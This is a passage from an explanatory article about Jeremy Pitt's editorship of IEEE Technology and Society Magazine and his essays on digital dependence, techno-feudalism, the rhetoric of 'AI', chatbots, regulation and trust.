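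Pitt seldom uses the name, which appears in the titles of only two of his listed publications, the book and the essay. The Athens course was called *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, and a 2025 chapter with Scott, Mertzani, Smit and two others was titled *Software Engineering and Society Engineering for Self-organising Multi-agent Systems*. His political concerns are older than the name. In *The Reinvention of Social Capital for Socio-Technical Systems* (2014), he and Nowak complained that governing elites seemed to have a growing distaste for the people they governed.

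Pitt was also not the first to connect anarchism with self-organising systems. Thomas Swann points to a 1966 essay in which the British anarchist Colin Ward wrote that cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, led in a similar direction to anarchism.

None of the three books seems to have had an independent published review. Katina Michael praised the two edited volumes when the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology announced Pitt as her successor at the magazine, but she had co-written the chapter on implants in the first. One outside reader, Brad Venner, mentioned the 2021 book on his blog in January 2025 but did not assess its politics.

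## What did he do as a magazine editor, and what has he said about AI?

Pitt edited IEEE Technology and Society Magazine from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2023, a run of 24 issues. The magazine is a quarterly from IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology about how technology affects people and politics, and how they affect it. Most of his public arguments about AI and technology companies appeared in the magazine. His essays are opinion pieces that rely on examples and other people's research, and they are often sarcastic.

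### Six years as editor

Before he became editor, Pitt was an associate editor of the magazine and spent about four years guest-editing special issues and sections, including one on drones in 2014. His predecessor, Katina Michael, had served two three-year terms. When the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology announced his appointment, he said that scientists could no longer distance themselves from the consequences of their inventions, because "design is never neutral".

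His first editorial, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), discussed parkrun, the free weekly runs that volunteers organise, as an example of collective action. In it he said he wanted the magazine's articles to cross disciplines, take positions supported by evidence, and include "positive thinking", such as design guidelines or policy proposals. He objected to what he called the "Oppenheimer defense", in which engineers plead that they only develop a technology and that its use is not their concern. He wanted them to ask "should we do this?" as well as "can we do this?"

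In July 2018 Pitt called for papers for a special issue on digital democracy, and in 2019 the magazine published a special issue drawn from IEEE's 2018 symposium on technology and society. Guest editors including Roba Abbas, of the University of Wollongong, introduced an issue on public interest technology in September 2021. The June 2022 issue was on "modern indentured servitude". In 2020 Pitt had used "indentured servitude" to mean a contract that heavily favours one side and that the other can hardly escape. He thought UK student loans were little better. An editorial in June 2022, posted under Pitt's name, suggested that websites should begin each session by acknowledging the user as the "traditional owner" of the data.

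Pitt's farewell essay, *The End of Exploring*, came out in the December 2023 issue and is mostly career advice for young researchers. He promises four lists of seven items, covering the parts of an academic's job, "pillars" of practice, dos and don'ts, but only the first list has seven, apparently as a joke. The last part of the job is having a life, which he places "somewhere in the far distance". He tells researchers to become known for a piece of work that others value, and to treat PhD students as future colleagues. He also warns them against using metrics to compare themselves with their peers. He argues that university league tables are misleading too, because a small change in rank may be due to chance.

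Ketra Schmitt of Concordia University in Montreal, already an associate editor, succeeded him. In her first editorial, *A Social Technical Journey to SSIT* (2024), she thanked Pitt for a year of training and wrote that nobody who works on technology can be apolitical.

### From customer loyalty to digital dependence

*From Trust and Loyalty to Lock-In and Digital Dependence* (2020), which Pitt wrote alone, describes how online companies went from courting their customers' loyalty to exploiting their dependence. He starts with a European research project of 1998–2000 to build a shopping system that "increased loyalty". Companies saw two ways to profit from loyalty. One was lock-in, when a customer can't change supplier without heavy costs. The other was the "segment of one", when a company has enough data to aim its marketing at a single person. With both, a platform could treat each user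 as a separate stream of revenue and no longer needed trust, which was unreliable.

The platforms then added psychological techniques, many of them familiar from gambling. Pitt gives the example of British betting terminals. The law fixed the share of stakes a machine had to pay back, but not how often players nearly won, and near wins keep people playing. He sees similar methods in video games that sell "loot boxes", lucky dips for items in the game. He also compares pulling down a social media feed to refresh it with pulling the arm of a slot machine. He calls the result *digital dependence*. Its symptoms include checking a phone hundreds of times a day and feeling it vibrate when it hasn't.

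Pitt admits that it is medically uncertain whether this is addiction. A simpler difficulty is that people may check their phones often because phones are useful. He returned to the question three years later in *Toxic Technology* (2023), also written alone, and borrowed a test from psychotherapy, under which a relationship is toxic if it does more harm than good and the person harmed finds it hard to leave.

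Pitt makes a good case that phones are hard to give up. Employers and banks use them to confirm identity, so someone who loses a phone may lose access to work email and money at once. Insurance against the loss may be valid only if the owner turns on location tracking, so the owner gives up data as well as paying for the policy. He also lists six cognitive biases that keep people attached to their phones. One is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Another is self-blame, which makes people who have wasted an evening on cat videos angry with themselves rather than with the company behind the service.

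But most people would also find it hard to give up running water, so the argument needs the other half of the test, that phones do more harm than good. Pitt concedes that quantifying this is "extremely problematic". He also expects people to dismiss studies of the harm because of confirmation bias. He may be right, but this makes it hard to say what evidence would count against him. His objections to particular tricks, such as the near win, don't depend on whether phones do more harm than good overall. In 2020 he called for regulation of psychological manipulation, political advertising and deliberate misinformation, and a government could regulate these without deciding whether phones are toxic.

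### Techno-feudalism

Six months after the first of these essays, Pitt gave his explanation of why governments hold back from regulating. In *The BigTech-Academia-Parliamentary Complex and Techno-Feudalism* (2020), he borrows the idea of an "iron triangle", three groups that supply one another with money and favours. The usual example is the US military, arms manufacturers and Congress. In Pitt's version, universities supply graduates to technology companies, the companies lobby politicians, and the politicians fund universities. Favours can also go the other way, with companies funding academics, who advise politicians, who regulate the companies.

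Pitt thinks universities in this position teach what employers want and neglect professional ethics. He also complains that funders favour short-term work by asking researchers to quantify economic impact. His example, in *The Unbelievable Pointlessness of Impact* (2022), is WISARD, a pattern-recognition system that Igor Aleksander and colleagues built at Imperial in 1984. Funders had often rejected proposals for such research on the grounds that neural networks didn't work, but most AI is now based on them. However, one success chosen in hindsight can't show how often funders are wrong.

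*Techno-feudalism* is Pitt's term for what happens when companies become too powerful for the state to govern or tax. Medieval monarchs granted land to aristocrats in return for military service, and peasants had to work the land. In Pitt's analogy, an elected government lets a company dominate an area such as search or transport, in return for political support, money and jobs for former politicians. The users are the "info-peasantry", who hand over data on terms they can't negotiate. As remedies, he wants an effective corporation tax, and a graduate tax if students have to pay for their education at all.

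The writer Evgeny Morozov objects to this vocabulary, though he was not replying to Pitt. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, he points out that scholars have long disagreed about what feudalism was, and that this confusion has carried over into debates about techno-feudalism. Marxists, for example, use the word mainly for an economic system in which landlords take the surplus that peasants produce. Pitt's definition includes both a political bargain and the taking of data, and he doesn't say which makes the arrangement feudal. Users can also close an account, whereas many peasants couldn't leave the land. Pitt's earlier point about lock-in is a partial answer, since leaving a platform may cut people off from friends or work.

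Pitt's argument about tax would still hold without the medieval comparison. He gives too little evidence for the triangle, especially for the claim that company money could affect the advice academics give. He writes that there is "no suggestion that this happens", but in the same sentence he hints that it does by mentioning research on funding bias.

The publication list *Jeremy V. Pitt* includes a September 2025 piece called *On the Abolition of All Big Tech Organizations*. Abolition would go well beyond taxing them. But the title may be partly a literary allusion, since it echoes *On the Abolition of All Political Parties*, an essay by the French philosopher Simone Weil, whose ideas about obligations featured in one of the magazine's 2020 editorials.

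### AI and "AI"

Pitt's best-developed argument about AI is in *AI vs "AI"* (Lewis, Marsh and Pitt, 2021). His co-authors, Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, were both at Ontario Tech University in Canada and were associate editors of the magazine. Marsh researches trust in computing. The paper opens with a call-centre company that proposed to watch its staff at home through their webcams, using an "artificial intelligence system" to scan for breaches of the rules, such as using a phone.

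They distinguish AI from "AI". AI without quotation marks is technology, ranging from simple rule-following programs to the "synthetic minds" that people might one day build. "AI" in quotation marks is a *speech act*, an act performed by saying something, as people make a promise by saying "I promise". A company that calls its webcam system "AI" encourages staff to imagine the brilliant computers of science fiction, when the system only classifies images and checks rules. If staff come to believe it has its own judgement, managers can blame it for whatever goes wrong. Companies can then use the label, in the essay's phrase, "to exert control without responsibility".

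Lewis and colleagues' other main example is from 2020, when an algorithm awarded exam grades to final-year school students in the UK and the public blamed it for the results. They reply that the algorithm almost certainly did what people had designed it to do with the data it had.

In both examples people had decided what the system should do, so it is easy to see who was responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* deals with a harder case, which the philosopher Matthias raised in 2004. Some programs change as they learn, so their makers have less control over what the programs do. Lewis and colleagues treat "it learned stuff" as an excuse, and it often is one. A company also chooses whether to release a program it can't fully control. But taking a reckless risk is different from intending the result, and their essay doesn't separate the two. The difference matters more in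 2026, when AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The three also disagree with Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and ethics, who argued in 2018 that nobody can trust AI because trust exists only between peers. They reply that people trust service dogs, which are not their peers and have never promised them anything. They prefer Diego Gambetta's definition, in which trust is roughly a person's estimate of how likely another agent is to do something that affects that person's own choices. Alberto Giubilini sets out a view closer to Bryson's on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, that tools can be reliable or unreliable but are not the kind of thing anyone can trust. The dog example doesn't fully answer this view, because a dog is not a tool in the way a spreadsheet is. Gambetta's definition also makes it hard to distinguish trusting a machine from predicting what it will do.

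Lewis and colleagues say, though, that Bryson is "right on the mark" about responsibility. They expect people to trust machines regardless of what academics say, so they ask for explanations of what a system does, how and why it does it, and why it does it that way, in terms the people affected can understand.

Pitt joined a related debate the same spring. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on human-computer interaction, had written about human control of AI in the journal Issues in Science and Technology. Michael, Abbas and Pitt replied in its forum with "Maintaining control over AI".

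### What he said about chatbots in 2023

Pitt was the sole author of *ChatSh\*t and Other Conversations* (2023), which he based on a talk he gave at a workshop in Germany that June, about seven months after ChatGPT's public release. He accepts that chatbots are a powerful and convenient way to get knowledge that people once had to get from an expert or a manual. But he raises six worries, which he labels fraud, greed, sustainability, theft and two kinds of "cognitive deskilling".

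Under fraud, he describes researchers receiving requests for papers they never wrote, because a chatbot had invented plausible titles. He also fears that people will pick chatbots trained to suit their opinions, until different groups no longer share the same facts. Under greed, he predicts that companies will offer a free service until they dominate the market, then slip advertising into the answers or charge for better versions. Under sustainability, he discusses the electricity and fresh water that training uses, and under theft, he discusses companies that train image generators on artists' work without crediting them.

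He applies the point about charging to mental health. He expects that a chatbot better than a human counsellor would go to people who can afford it, and a worse one to people who can't afford a human, so inequality would grow either way. This argument leaves out people who currently have no counsellor at all, although Pitt mentions the shortage of counsellors. A mediocre chatbot might help or harm them, and only trials could show which.

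The two worries about deskilling are closest to his research on self-government. One is that programmers will be able to assemble pieces of code but not repair them. The other is that students who have a chatbot write their arguments won't learn to analyse evidence and persuade others, and people without those skills can't take much part in running a community. In the village with one battery, they could vote on the evening cap but would struggle to argue for changing it.

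AI can now do far more of a programmer's work than it could when Pitt wrote. That makes it even more important that the person in charge can judge the result, which was Pitt's concern.

### Why regulation might not be enough

In 2020 Pitt called regulation the only way to bring about meaningful change in the short term. By 2023 he doubted that meaningful regulation would come until somebody broke the iron triangle. *The Stuff We Swim in*, a paper in the December 2023 issue, argues that regulation alone will not lead to "justifiable trust" in AI. One of its premises is that people now see technology such as a chatbot as a "social actor" rather than a passive instrument. Simon Powers is the first of the paper's twelve authors and Pitt is the fifth, with Linnyk, Lewis and Marsh also among them, so its claims can't be credited to Pitt in particular.

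ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, has published the opposite view. *Why We Should Care About Artificial Intelligence Ethics Frameworks* argues that trustworthy AI should mean only AI that complies with regulation, because companies can ignore voluntary ethical principles, and that compliance would then build trust. That is a fair criticism of voluntary principles, but a company can comply with a weak law, and its customers may then trust it more than they should. The word "justifiable" in the paper's title allows for this. The Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, published a position between the two. *If "trust is a must," three practical things that AI regulators need to do* treats the EU's rules as fundamental to public trust but adds that regulators must also earn trust.

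Pitt has continued to write about trust since stepping down as editor. He was an author on *What's It Like to Trust an LLM: The Devolution of Trust Psychology?*, a paper about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that the magazine published in September 2025.

### Catastrophic risk and alignment

Pitt has addressed catastrophic risk from AI directly, but only in passing. In the 2023 chatbot essay he calls talk of "singularities", when machine intelligence would escape human control, "arguably a domain of sheer speculation". He thinks it distracts people from what technology companies are doing now, and remarks that exaggerated threats to humanity are good for share prices. He concludes that the "AI" does not "currently" present the existential threat, which leaves open whether it could in future. He blames "the system", meaning the companies, universities and regulators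 that let technology intrude unchecked.

*The Stuff We Swim in* is harsher. Its abstract dismisses calls by senior researchers for a halt in AI development as "pusillanimous and self-exculpating". This criticizes the researchers' motives but doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger.

Lewis, Marsh and Pitt took the long-term possibilities more seriously in 2021. They wrote that machines were still far from the human mind in many respects but had "wildly surpassed it" in others. They also wrote that no AI could yet bear responsibility for its actions. They imagined a future synthetic mind more powerful than people, and gave that as a reason to think now about how people treat machines.

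None of these essays discusses AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend, but that is not evidence of his view. The closest subject on his publication list is machine ethics. In 2019 he co-authored *Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems* in Proceedings of the IEEE.
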